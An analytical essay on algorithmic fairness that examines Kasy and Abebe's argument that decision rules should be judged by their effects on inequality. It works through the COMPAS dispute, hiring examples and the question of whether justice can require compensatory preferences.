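# Whether justice can require automated decisions to favour disadvantaged groups

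## Automated decisions and the usual tests of fairness

Banks, employers, universities and courts use software to help make decisions about people. The software estimates something about each person, such as the chance of repaying a loan or of committing another crime, and a rule turns the estimate into a yes or a no. Computer scientists, economists, lawyers and philosophers study when such decisions are fair, in a field called algorithmic fairness. Most of the field's tests compare social groups, and most rest on the idea that people of equal merit should have equal prospects, whatever their group.

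The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe challenged that idea in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021). They argued that equal treatment within one algorithm can coexist with great inequality outside it, and that unequal treatment that compensates for existing inequality might reduce inequality overall. This is a claim about effects, and it leaves open the harder questions of whether justice permits such treatment, gives a reason for it, or requires it.

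Kasy's *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (2024) illustrates the disagreement with two invented cases. In one, a company promotes the employees who an algorithm predicts will add most to future profits. Emily and Greg, who are white, are promoted over Lakisha and Jamal, who are Black. An audit finds that the algorithm used past data to rate Lakisha as more likely than her colleagues to have children and Jamal as more likely to have elderly relatives to look after, which might limit their work outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system does not discriminate, because it maximises profit as intended.

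In the other case, a university admits students based on their university grades as predicted from school grades, test scores and demographic information. The university has long had few minority students, so it sets a different cutoff for each demographic group, which corrects part of the shortfall. John, a rejected white applicant, complains. An auditor finds the algorithm biased because it treated applicants with the same predicted grades differently.

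The economist and the auditor both check whether decisions follow predicted merit, and neither considers how the decisions affect the people concerned. "Merit" here is a technical term for whatever the decision-maker wants to select for, such as productivity, repayment or exam results, and it implies nothing about what anyone deserves.

### The decision rule in symbols

Kasy and Abebe use the same notation for all such cases. The decision-maker knows some features X of each applicant, such as grades or work history. A is 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and X may or may not include A. M is merit, which nobody can observe at the time of the decision. W is the decision, with W = 1 for a positive decision and W = 0 for a refusal. A decision rule w(x) gives the chance that a person with features x gets W = 1.

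Each positive decision costs the decision-maker c. For an employer c is the wage. A university with a fixed number of places pays no wage for a student, but each admission uses up a place that somebody else could have filled, and c stands for what that place is worth. The decision-maker wants to make

$$E[W \cdot (M - c)]$$

as large as possible: merit minus cost, counted for the people selected and averaged over all applicants. Since M is hidden, the best available substitute is predicted merit, m(x), the average merit of people with features x. An applicant with features x then adds w(x) · (m(x) − c) on average. That is a gain if m(x) is above c and a loss if it is below, so the best rule is a plain cutoff: select if predicted merit exceeds c, and otherwise refuse.

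The company in Kasy's promotion case follows this rule exactly. The university has two cutoffs, a lower one for minority applicants, so applicants whose predicted merit falls between them are admitted only if they belong to a minority. This is unequal treatment because people with the same predicted merit have different chances depending on their group. Unequal treatment is a compensatory preference when it favours a disadvantaged group and aims to offset existing inequality.

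### Three tests on 200 applicants

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each group. A recruit either succeeds in the job (M = 1) or does not (M = 0), and c is 0.5, so hiring is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 50%. The employer uses the features to sort applicants into those with strong files, 80% of whom would succeed, and those with weak files, 30% of whom would. Sixty applicants in the advantaged group have strong files, compared with 20 in the disadvantaged group. The base rate, the share of a group that would succeed, is therefore 60% in the advantaged group and 40% in the disadvantaged group. Under the cutoff rule, the employer hires every applicant with a strong file and none with a weak file.

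| | Advantaged group (A = 0) | Disadvantaged group (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 60 | 40 |
| Hired, would succeed | 48 | 16 |
| Hired, would not succeed | 12 | 4 |
| Refused, would succeed | 12 | 24 |
| Refused, would not succeed | 28 | 56 |
| Share of those hired who would succeed | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of a job for those who would succeed | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of a job for those who would not | 30% | 7% |
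| Share of the whole group hired | 60% | 20% |

Predictive parity holds if the people selected have the same average merit in every group:

$$E[M \mid W=1, A=1] = E[M \mid W=1, A=0]$$

The employer passes because the rate is 80% in both groups. Economists call this comparison the hit-rate test, and Kasy gives the standard example of police searching cars for drugs. If searches turn up drugs more often in white drivers' cars than in Black drivers' cars, the police are presumably searching Black drivers on weaker grounds.

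Equal error rates look at the same table from the applicants' side. People of the same merit must have the same chance of selection in every group:

$$P(W=1 \mid M=m, A=1) = P(W=1 \mid M=m, A=0) \quad \text{for every } m$$

The employer fails badly on equal error rates. An applicant who would do the job well has an 80% chance of being hired if they are in the advantaged group and a 40% chance if they are in the disadvantaged one. Narrowing that gap would mean hiring some applicants with weak files from the disadvantaged group while refusing applicants with equally weak files from the advantaged group, so equalising error rates can require unequal treatment.

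Demographic parity ignores merit altogether. It asks only that every group have the same share of positive decisions:

$$P(W=1 \mid A=1) = P(W=1 \mid A=0)$$

The employer also fails demographic parity, since it hires 60% of the advantaged group and 20% of the disadvantaged group. It could comply by hiring 40 more applicants with weak files from the disadvantaged group, but then only 28 of its 60 recruits from that group (47%) would succeed, and it would no longer meet predictive parity. An employer could also meet demographic parity in bad faith, by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other.

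In the example, everyone above the cutoff has the same predicted merit, so a single cutoff guarantees predictive parity. With finer predictions, it may not. If most recruits from one group score well above the cutoff and most from the other score just above it, their average merit differs even though the cutoff was the same. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2017) therefore distinguishes predictive parity from calibration, which requires that, among people with the same score, the predicted event be equally frequent in every group. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given cutoff.

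The term "balance" is used inconsistently in this literature. Kasy and Abebe use it for equal error rates, but in the 2024 review Kasy uses "balance for the positive class" for predictive parity. Kasy also writes D for the decision and w for the cost in the review.

### Why predictive parity and equal error rates conflict

An employer with better information may still fail one of the two tests. Suppose new information let it give members of the disadvantaged group the same chances of being hired as members of the advantaged group, 80% for those who would succeed and 30% for those who would not. It would hire 32 of the 40 who would succeed and 18 of the 60 who would not. The error rates would then be equal across the groups, but predictive parity would fail because 64% of these 50 recruits would succeed, compared with 80% of recruits from the advantaged group.

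The numbers are not to blame. Write p for a group's base rate, v for the share of those selected who have merit, t for the chance of selection among people with merit, and f for the chance among people without it. Chouldechova showed that in any group

$$f = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot t$$

Under predictive parity, the share of selected people who have merit is the same in both groups. Suppose people with merit are also equally likely to be selected in either group, but merit is more common in one group than in the other. Then the share of people without merit who are selected must differ between the groups. The only useful exception is a rule that never selects anyone without merit, since that share is then zero in both groups.

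Kasy closes that gap with a slightly stronger version, simplified from a 2016 result by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan. It requires average merit to be equal across groups among the people refused as well as among the people selected. Each group can be divided into four cells, according to whether people are selected and whether they have merit. Equal average merit means that the ratio of people with merit to people without it is the same in both groups, both among the selected and among the refused. Equal error rates mean that the ratio of selected to refused is the same in both groups at each level of merit. Each cell therefore makes up the same share of both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no rule can equalise both average merit and error rates.

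With perfect prediction the conflict disappears. An employer who could see M would hire exactly the people who would succeed and satisfy predictive parity and equal error rates together, while still hiring 60 from one group and 40 from the other. Kasy also proves that near-perfect is nearly as good. Let R be the profit lost by comparison with an employer who sees M. Then the difference between the groups in the chance of selection, for people of the same merit m, is at most

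$$\frac{R}{\min(c, 1-c)} \left( \frac{1}{P(A=1, M=m)} + \frac{1}{P(A=0, M=m)} \right)$$

The result is correct but weak where errors are common. In the hiring example, 52 of the 200 decisions are wrong, and the bound for applicants who would succeed is about 2.2. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so at that level of accuracy the bound places no limit on the difference between them.

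### The dispute over COMPAS

Without COMPAS, these tests of fairness might have interested only specialists. COMPAS is a commercial score from the company Northpointe that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. American courts and officials use it in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. Race is not among its inputs. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Here W = 1 means a high risk score, which is bad for the defendant, and the predicted outcome is reoffending.

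ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted every score of 5 or more as high. It found that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a high score, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe rejected this conclusion outright in the *Response to ProPublica* from equivant, the firm behind the Northpointe products, and defended the score on predictive parity. ProPublica's own tables give this defence some support, since 63% of Black defendants with high scores reoffended, as did 59% of white defendants with high scores.

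The score passed one side's test and failed the other's, and Chouldechova explained why this was almost unavoidable. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With the white base rate and the Black defendants' figures for v and t, her equation gives an f of 27%, well below the Black defendants' 45%. Chouldechova also found large gaps in error rates when she used a stricter cutoff between high and low scores than ProPublica's, which some critics had thought too low.

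*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica's data set was built, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts the shares of high scorers who reoffended, but it barely affects the error rates on which ProPublica's charge depends. A more serious worry is that "reoffending" here means a new arrest. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, policing accounts for part of the difference in base rates.

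The choice of test can affect how long people spend in jail. Chouldechova considers a court that gives one penalty to everyone with a high score and a lighter one to everyone else. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in error rates. If a high score adds 100 days, ProPublica's figures imply that, among those who would not reoffend, Black defendants serve an average of 21 days more than white defendants. This can happen even when the score satisfies predictive parity.

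The principle that like cases deserve like treatment does not settle the matter, because it supports both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that it could mean that people who behave alike should get the same score, or that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend. Philosophers are divided in the same way. Brian Hedden defends calibration, because a score that meant different things for Black and white defendants would amount to treating them differently on account of their group. Babic and Johnson King look instead at whether a decision-maker cares equally about each group, and take the ratio of false alarms to missed cases as evidence. By ProPublica's counts, that ratio was 805 to 532 for Black defendants and 349 to 461 for white defendants, so COMPAS erred towards severity with Black defendants and towards leniency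 with white ones.

(The encyclopedia's entry slips in defining the false positive rate. It divides the false alarms by everyone flagged as high risk, when the divisor should be everyone who did not reoffend. On the mistaken definition the COMPAS figures come out at 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white ones, and ProPublica's finding appears to reverse.)

Some doubt that any of these measures can settle what is fair. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a nebulous relationship with what happens to people in the real world. But even taken at face value, the tests at issue over COMPAS concern equal treatment, and the dispute was over whether a court owes the same treatment to people with the same score or to people with the same conduct. The university that rejected John, however, deliberately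 gave applicants of the same predicted merit different chances, and a large enough preference of that kind violates both predictive parity and equal error rates. The auditor treated this failure as decisive, but it remains an open question whether justice could still require a rule that fails these tests.

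## The argument of Kasy and Abebe

Kasy and Abebe criticise the usual definitions of fairness on three grounds. They then propose to judge a decision rule by how it changes the distribution of outcomes that matter to the people affected, such as income or days in jail.

### Three criticisms of the fairness tests

One criticism is that predictive parity and equal error rates use the decision-maker's definition of merit, so they measure how well a rule serves the decision-maker. People can apply these tests without asking why merit is unequal or who defined it. In the promotion case, family duties lower the "merit" of Lakisha and Jamal only because the company profits from work outside regular hours.

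In the 2024 review, Kasy traces the approach to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1957 defined one kind of discrimination, now called taste-based, as a departure from profit maximisation. On that definition, an employer can rate applicants lower for belonging to a group and still count as fair, if group membership helps to predict productivity. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, calls the underlying view implicitly libertarian, since libertarians count outcomes as just if they come from private property and voluntary exchange, however unequal they are.

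Kasy and Abebe also call the tests "narrowly bracketed". An auditor compares how a single algorithm treats applicants and ignores inequalities between them outside it. A bank that lends to two groups on identical terms could pass every test in the previous section even if one group has a tenth of the other's wealth.

Finally, Kasy and Abebe criticise the tests for overlooking inequality within the groups they compare. They draw on intersectional critiques, in particular the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on violence against women of colour. For example, a lender could satisfy demographic parity by race, approving the same share of Black and white applicants, while refusing nearly every Black woman.

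The criticisms do not apply equally to every measure. Kasy's (2026) lecture slides, *Fairness and machine learning*, list equal error rates among the measures with all three limitations and demographic parity among those with only some. Demographic parity ignores merit, so the first criticism does not apply to it, but it still covers only one algorithm and compares only groups. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar treatment, so it does not compare groups. However, somebody must decide who counts as similar, and an employer will probably judge similarity by merit.

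A defender of the tests could accept all these criticisms. An audit of a company's accounts can be sound without revealing whether it pollutes rivers, and a test for discrimination may likewise detect only one of several wrongs. Kasy himself grants that the tests have some diagnostic use. He cites a healthcare algorithm, studied by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, that used patients' past costs as a proxy for their needs. It gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients, because costs also depend on income and insurance. Comparing patients of equal health exposes this error. The criticisms therefore count against treating a pass as proof that a rule is just, but not against using the tests to find mistakes.

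### Why a perfectly informed employer passes

Kasy and Abebe formalise the complaint about merit in Observation 1, which covers the earlier case of perfect prediction. If merit is either 0 or 1, c lies between the two, and the employer can see merit, then the most profitable rule satisfies predictive parity, whether the employer hires half of the disadvantaged group or one person in a hundred. An employer can violate predictive parity only by pursuing something other than profit, measuring merit wrongly, or lacking information.

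Kasy and Abebe say that such an employer is fair "by definition". That is right for equal error rates, because an employer who sees merit and applies a single cutoff treats people of equal merit alike. It holds for predictive parity only when merit has two levels, as one of their examples shows. Scaled up to 800 applicants, the example has 400 people in the disadvantaged group, 100 each with merit 0, 1, 2 and 3, and 400 in the advantaged group, 200 with merit 1 and 200 with merit 2. Each hire costs 0.7. An employer who sees merit and maximises profit hires the 700 people with merit of at least 1. Average merit is then 2 among recruits from the disadvantaged group and 1.5 among those from the advantaged group, so the employer fails predictive parity despite perfect information and a single cutoff.

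Real employers do not see merit, and Kasy's bound on the gap in selection rates, given in the previous section, extends the result to those who come close. The proof takes three steps. Each wrong decision costs the employer at least the smaller of c and 1 − c, so a small loss of profit R implies few wrong decisions. If there are few wrong decisions overall, there are few in each group at each level of merit, unless that set of people is very small. And if the error rates of both groups are close to zero, they are close to each other. With 2 wrong decisions among the 200 applicants of the hiring example, the chance of a job for people who would succeed could differ between the groups by at most 8 percentage points. Kasy proves a matching bound for predictive parity:

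$$\big|E[M \mid W=1, A=1] - E[M \mid W=1, A=0]\big| \le \frac{R}{\min(c,1-c)}\left(\frac{1}{P(A=1,W=1)} + \frac{1}{P(A=0,W=1)}\right)$$

He overstates the result when he concludes that profit maximisation implies fairness. The employer with 200 applicants follows the most profitable rule open to it, yet it earns only 24 of the 50 units that perfect knowledge would bring and fails the test of equal error rates. Accurate prediction, rather than the pursuit of profit alone, brings an employer close to fairness. This may strengthen the underlying criticism, because as prediction improves, employers will pass the tests more easily while any inequality that comes from unequal merit will remain.

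### Measuring what a rule does to inequality

To judge effects, one has to know how each person would fare after either decision. Let Y¹ be a person's outcome after a positive decision and Y⁰ the outcome after a refusal. The outcome that occurs is

$$Y = W \cdot Y^1 + (1-W) \cdot Y^0$$

Y⁰ is how well off a person is without the job. Anyone who cares about inequality has to consider it, but an employer can ignore it because profit depends only on merit and cost. Kasy and Abebe then choose a statistic, ν, that summarises the distribution of outcomes. This could be the variance, the gap between groups, or the average of Y^γ with γ below 1, which gives more weight to gains for people who have little.

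Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, compare judging algorithms by fairness criteria with judging them by outcomes. They ask whether people behind a "veil of ignorance", who choose how to structure society before learning their own social identity, could arrive at the usual fairness criteria. They find the two approaches fundamentally different. Moving from fairness criteria to outcomes therefore changes the question, and better measurement alone will not reconcile the answers.

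Proposition 1 of Kasy and Abebe shows where the answers diverge. Start from a decision rule w\*(x) and change it slightly, to w\*(x) + ε · dw(x), where dw(x) says whose chances rise or fall and ε is a small number. Let μ be the decision-maker's expected profit and π the difference between the groups in the average merit of those selected, which is zero under predictive parity. Per unit of ε, the three quantities change by

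$$d\mu = E[dw(X)\, l(X)], \qquad d\pi = E[dw(X)\, p(X)], \qquad d\nu = E[dw(X)\, n(X)]$$

The effect on profit is l(x) = m(x) − c, predicted merit minus cost. The effect on fairness, p(x), depends on how a person compares with those already selected from the same group. For the disadvantaged group it is

$$p(x) = \frac{m(x) - E[M \mid W=1, A=1]}{P(W=1, A=1)}$$

and for the advantaged group it is the corresponding expression with a minus sign in front. Selecting someone below the group's current average pulls that average down, and pulls harder if the group has few people selected so far.

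The effect on inequality uses a tool from statistics, the influence function IF(y), which measures how much ν would change if slightly more people had the outcome y. For the variance it is

$$IF(y) = (y - E[Y])^2 - \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

so adding people far from the mean raises the variance and adding people near it lowers the variance. A positive decision takes a person away from Y⁰ and puts them at Y¹. The effect is therefore the difference between the two values:

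$$n(x) = E[IF(Y^1) - IF(Y^0) \mid X = x]$$

Dividing that difference by Y¹ − Y⁰ gives the person's welfare weight, which is the change in ν per unit of a small gain to that person. When ν is the variance, the weight is about 2(Y − E[Y]), which is negative for people below the mean, whose gains reduce inequality, and positive for people above it.

Profit depends on merit and inequality depends on outcomes, so pursuing profit need not reduce inequality. This mismatch does not arise if the decision-maker's aim is to reduce inequality, which is the case that *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) considers. A public agency might have that aim, but a company seldom will.

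Kasy and Abebe also use the proposition to show how to audit an algorithm. The auditor estimates n(x) from data, averages its product with the proposed change in each person's chances, and multiplies the result by α, the share of the relevant population that the algorithm decides about. If the relevant population is a whole country and an employer screens one resident in 10,000, the effect on national inequality is one ten-thousandth of the effect among the employer's applicants. Almost any single decision rule therefore looks unimportant on the wide view that Kasy and Abebe recommend.

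### Ending a hiring subsidy

Their main illustration is a reform that abolishes affirmative action. The population divides into four equal parts: people with and without merit in the disadvantaged group, and the same in the advantaged group. The employer can see merit, and c lies between 0 and 1. Each person's outcome is

$$Y = (1-A) + W$$

Members of the advantaged group start with one unit, members of the disadvantaged group start with none, and a job adds one unit for anyone who gets it. At first the government pays the employer a subsidy of 1 for each person hired from the disadvantaged group, which makes it profitable to hire all of them. Then the subsidy ends, and the employer hires on merit alone.

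| | Job with subsidy? | Outcome | Job without subsidy? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged, merit 1 | Yes | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, merit 0 | Yes | 1 | No | 0 |
| Advantaged, merit 1 | Yes | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Advantaged, merit 0 | No | 1 | No | 1 |
| Mean outcome | | 1.25 | | 1 |
| Variance of outcomes | | 3/16 | | 1/2 |

With the subsidy, three quarters of the population have an outcome of 1 and one quarter have 2, so the variance is 3/4 · (1/4)² + 1/4 · (3/4)² = 3/16. Without the subsidy, a quarter have 0, half have 1 and a quarter have 2, so the variance is 1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 1 = 1/2. Removing the subsidy also doubles the gap between the groups from 0.5 to 1.

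Under the subsidy, however, the employer fails the fairness test, predictive parity, because recruits from the disadvantaged group have an average merit of 0.5 and recruits from the advantaged group an average of 1. After the reform both averages are 1, so the employer passes.

Proposition 1 explains the reversal. These are its three quantities under the merit rule, with the variance as the measure of inequality:

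| Hiring more people who are | Effect on profit, l | Effect on π, p | Effect on variance, n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged, merit 1 | 1 − c | 0 | −1 |
| Disadvantaged, merit 0 | −c | −4 | −1 |
| Advantaged, merit 1 | 1 − c | 0 | +1 |
| Advantaged, merit 0 | −c | +4 | +1 |

The employer loses c on any recruit without merit, whichever group they come from. But a job raises a disadvantaged person from 0 to the mean of 1, which reduces inequality, and raises an advantaged person from the mean to 2, which increases it. Suppose the employer hires a tenth of the disadvantaged people without merit, so that these recruits make up 2.5% of the population. The table gives a fall in variance of 0.025, and the exact figure is 0.026.

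The reform also cuts hiring from three quarters of the population to half, which accounts for all of the welfare loss that Kasy and Abebe report. The average of Y^γ falls by exactly 1/4 for every positive γ, because Y drops from 1 to 0 for a quarter of the population. This includes γ = 1, which gives the plain average, where inequality carries no weight.

The rise in variance is more robust. When a job adds one unit for everyone,

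$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(Y^0) + \mathrm{Var}(W) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y^0, W)$$

The covariance is negative if jobs go mainly to people who would otherwise have little. The three terms are 1/4, 3/16 and −1/4 under the subsidy, and 1/4, 1/4 and 0 after it ends. Their sum rises by 5/16, of which 4/16 comes from ending the preference and only 1/16 from the change in the number of jobs.

The paper's other two examples fail the same check. In one, an employer who knows only each applicant's group hires everybody, because average merit in both groups exceeds c. The employer then learns to observe merit and hires only those who have it. Outcomes equal W, so their variance rises from 0. But everyone starts from the same Y⁰, so the covariance is zero whatever the employer does, and a lottery for the same number of jobs would have produced the same variance. The initial verdict of unfairness is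 also odd, because an employer who hires everybody satisfies demographic parity and equal error rates and fails only predictive parity.

In the other example, with 800 applicants, a reform compels the employer to satisfy predictive parity. The employer complies by refusing the 200 advantaged applicants with merit 1, which raises the average merit of those hired from that group to 2. Outcomes are M + W, and their variance rises from 1.23 to 1.61. This is pure levelling down, because 200 people lose their jobs and nobody gains. But an employer who filled the same 500 jobs strictly by merit, drawing lots among applicants with equal merit, would produce an identical distribution of outcomes. The employer could also have complied by hiring the 100 disadvantaged applicants with merit 0, so that all 800 had jobs. That would have cut the variance to 0.75, but the fairness requirement increased inequality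 because refusing applicants was slightly more profitable, at 650 units against 640.

Taxpayers also have to fund the subsidy in the affirmative-action example, but the calculation of inequality leaves them out. The subsidy costs half a unit per member of the population, and half of that money goes to the employer for hiring people it would have hired anyway.

### When the number of jobs is fixed

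Most selection problems have a limited number of places, so a fair comparison keeps that number constant. Suppose the employer in the affirmative-action example always hires half the population. If a share s of the disadvantaged group gets jobs, then a share 1 − s of the advantaged group does too. The mean outcome is then always 1, and the variance is 1 − s. The table assumes that the employer picks people with merit first within each group.

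| Disadvantaged group with jobs | Advantaged group with jobs | Variance | Between-group gap | Recruits with merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1/2 | 1 | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 1/4 | 1/2 | 75% |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Selecting on merit gives the top row, with a variance of 1/2. A lottery would give the same variance, because merit is equally common in both groups here, so selecting on it leaves the existing gap unchanged. Where merit is rarer in the disadvantaged group, as among the 200 applicants in the hiring example, selecting on merit does worse than a lottery.

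The bottom row shows complete equality. Everyone ends up with exactly 1, and the mean is the same as under selection on merit. To achieve this, the employer must hire every member of the disadvantaged group, half of whom have no merit, and refuse every member of the advantaged group, including those with merit. In the 2024 review, Kasy uses a similar example, with Y = W − A, to show that equal welfare requires a higher rate of positive decisions for the disadvantaged group. There too, the only rates that equalise the groups are 100% for the disadvantaged group and 0% for the advantaged group.

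A smaller initial advantage does not necessarily make the remedy milder. Suppose members of the advantaged group start with 0.2 units instead of 1. The group averages are equal when 60% of the disadvantaged group and 40% of the advantaged group have jobs, and the variance is 0.24. Yet the variance keeps falling as the preference grows, reaching 0.16 when everyone in the disadvantaged group and no one in the advantaged group has a job. The disadvantaged group then has an average outcome of 1 and the advantaged group an average of 0.2, so the original gap has reversed and become four times as large. The variance still falls because outcomes within each group have become equal.

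Closing the between-group gap therefore requires only a moderate preference, while minimising the variance requires total exclusion. Neither measure takes account of output or of what anyone is owed. If justice requires a preference but not total exclusion, the limit has to come from something other than equality.

### What the outcomes leave out

Choosing by merit often protects people other than the decision-maker and the applicant. A hospital that hires a worse surgeon harms patients, and a court that releases a dangerous defendant may harm a future victim. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan lists efficiency as one of the two usual reasons for hiring the best qualified, and illustrates it with the owner of a widget factory, who makes the most money that way. Equality may justify a loss of profit, but it is harder to argue that it justifies deaths in surgery, and patients from the disadvantaged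 group would be among those at risk.

The formal model leaves out such people. Kasy assumes, for simplicity, that one person's outcome does not depend on the decision made about somebody else, but a patient's outcome plainly depends on whom the hospital hires. He replies briefly in his review, and credits the reply to an anonymous reviewer. He says that a measure of social welfare can be a weighted average of the welfare of the people subject to the decisions and the decision-maker's objective. If the hospital's objective is that patients survive, the average includes their interests through that objective.

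The reply answers the formal objection, but at some cost to the case for a preference. Take the version with jobs for half the population, and suppose a planner wants to maximise

$$\lambda \cdot E[W \cdot M] - \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

where E[W · M] is the share of the population who have both merit and a job, and λ is the weight on it. Hiring another 1% of the disadvantaged group in place of 1% of the advantaged group lowers the variance by 0.01 and the first quantity by 0.005. If λ is below 2, the planner should give every job to the disadvantaged group. If λ is above 2, the planner should hire strictly on merit. The whole decision turns on the weight, and the model does not supply one.

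The decision-maker's objective also represents third parties' interests poorly when the two diverge. A hospital that maximises revenue, for example, may neglect patients who cannot pay. It would be better to include patients and victims directly among the people whose welfare matters. Kasy allows this, since he leaves open whether the relevant society includes foreigners, future generations or animals. Including them would require changing the equation for Y, because each person's outcome would depend on decisions about others.

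*It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022) replies to Kasy and Abebe with a more radical objection based on relational equality, which concerns whether people stand as equals in their dealings with one another. It agrees that the usual idea of fairness is too narrow, but argues that a wider one requires entirely new formal models of welfare. The disagreement matters for compensatory preferences because incomes and standing can change independently. In the bottom row of the table above, everyone has the same outcome, but one group is completely excluded from employment. Someone who cares about relational equality could hardly call that a society of equals.

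### From "might reduce inequality" to "required"

Kasy and Abebe write only that compensatory treatment "might reduce overall inequality". Kasy's later statements are stronger. The 2024 review calls affirmative action and redistribution "generally good for equality of welfare". *The Political Economy of AI* repeats the "might", but a page later Kasy describes compensatory interventions as "always bad for fairness" and good for equality. The 2026 slides list them as bad for fairness and good for equality, without qualification.

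"Always" is too strong, because a preference can narrow a gap in error rates, as in the hiring example. How a preference affects equality depends on the covariance in the formula above. A preference makes outcomes more unequal if it goes to the richest members of a disadvantaged group and displaces the poorest members of an advantaged one. "Might" is still the right word, because Kasy and Abebe's only empirical evidence is a simulation with the COMPAS data.

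An argument that justice requires a compensatory preference needs five premises:

1. The compensatory preference reduces inequality.
2. Justice demands that reduction.
3. The preference wrongs nobody.
4. The duty to bring about the reduction falls on those who set the decision rule.
5. No better means of achieving it is available.

If all five premises hold, those who set the rule must adopt the preference. Weaker conclusions need fewer premises. A preference is permitted if it wrongs nobody. To show that justice gives a reason for it, one must show that it reduces inequality and that justice demands the reduction, but stronger reasons against the preference can still outweigh that reason. Some philosophers would also accept a requirement that wrongs somebody, provided the wrong is small compared with the injustice it removes. They would replace the third premise with a claim about how the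 wrong compares with that injustice.

The formal results in *Fairness, Equality, and Power* are almost entirely about whether a preference reduces inequality. Kasy and Abebe approach the question of what justice demands in the spirit of John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. They use it to show that the fairness tests have implications many people would reject, but this does not establish a duty to do anything else. Kasy comes closer to one in the review, where he writes that, under the welfare approach, improving the welfare of a group that is worse off on average should be a priority.

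He later questioned whether anyone could prove such a priority. In *Fair inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that judgements about society as a whole have no objective foundations, because they all trade one person's gains against another's losses. He suggests that people who take a normative position say openly that they are taking sides, for example with those who are worse off. A person who sides with the worse off has a motive for a compensatory preference. But a claim that justice requires this preference is also addressed to people on the other side, who will want a reason to accept it.

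Some of the advantaged applicants who lose jobs will say that the preference wrongs them. The other usual reason for hiring on merit, according to Mulligan, is that the best-qualified candidate deserves the job and suffers an injustice if somebody else gets it. This objection needs its own argument, because a prediction of profits doesn't establish who deserves a job. Still, in the version with jobs for half the population, a quarter of the population could raise it, because under complete equality every advantaged applicant with merit loses a job that selection on merit would have given them.

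The subsidy example also bears on who would have the duty to reduce inequality. The employer maximises profit throughout, without trying to reduce inequality, and hires more or fewer disadvantaged people as the government changes the price of hiring them. If justice demanded the more equal result, the example would fit a duty of the government at least as well as a duty of the employer. Kasy and Abebe focus instead on power, and ask who gets to choose an algorithm's objective. Whoever has the power to change a rule may naturally have a duty to change it, but that too needs an argument.

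The example also does not show that hiring is the right way to redistribute. Suppose the employer hires on merit, and the government then takes one unit from each person who has 2 and gives it to a person who has 0. Everyone ends up with 1, exactly as under total preference, and every recruit has merit. This idealised transfer has no administrative costs and does not affect anyone's willingness to work. Justice could require a preference in hiring only if real transfers are enough worse than this to justify the lost output and the rejection of better-qualified applicants.

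## Whether favouring a disadvantaged group reduces inequality

Kasy and Abebe's COMPAS simulation tests the first premise by comparing three ways of scoring the same defendants. The first, which they call affirmative action, lowers every Black defendant's score by one point and raises every white defendant's by one. The second keeps the actual scores. The third, perfect prediction, gives a 10 to everyone who reoffended within two years and a 1 to everyone else. A score of 5 or more again counts as high, and the outcome is days in jail.

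Nobody knows how long these people would have spent in jail with different scores, so Kasy and Abebe estimated it with a causal forest. This machine-learning method repeatedly divides people into small sets with similar features, compares the outcomes of people with different scores in each set, and averages the results. The features were race, sex, age, juvenile record, number of prior offences and degree of the charge.

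| | Preference | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants with high scores | 49% | 59% | 52% |
| White defendants with high scores | 47% | 35% | 40% |
| Black high scorers who reoffended | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| White high scorers who reoffended | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Average days in jail, Black | 49.1 | 53.0 | 65.9 |
| Average days in jail, white | 36.9 | 29.5 | 42.9 |
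| Black-white gap in days | 12.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
| Average days in jail, everyone | 44.2 | 43.6 | 56.7 |
| Interquartile range in days, everyone | 23.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |
| Standard deviation of log jail time, everyone | 1.81 | 1.89 | 2.10 |

The preference nearly halves the racial gap, from 23.5 days to 12.2. It also moves the scores further from predictive parity, since the difference in reoffending between Black and white high scorers grows from 4 percentage points to 12. Both results are what Kasy and Abebe's argument predicts.

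### Where the narrowing comes from

About two thirds of the narrowing comes from white defendants, the better-off group, spending longer in jail. Their average rises by 7.4 days, while the average for Black defendants falls by 3.9. The overall average rises slightly.

If a court instead lowered Black defendants' scores by one point and left white defendants' scores alone, then by the same estimates Black defendants would average 49.1 days in jail and white defendants 29.5. The gap would be 19.7 days, and average jail time across both groups would fall to about 41 days, since Black defendants make up some 60% of the data. This version harms no defendant, but it removes only a sixth of the gap. The rest of the narrowing under the earlier version consists of extra jail time for white defendants, and whether that has any value depends on why inequality matters.

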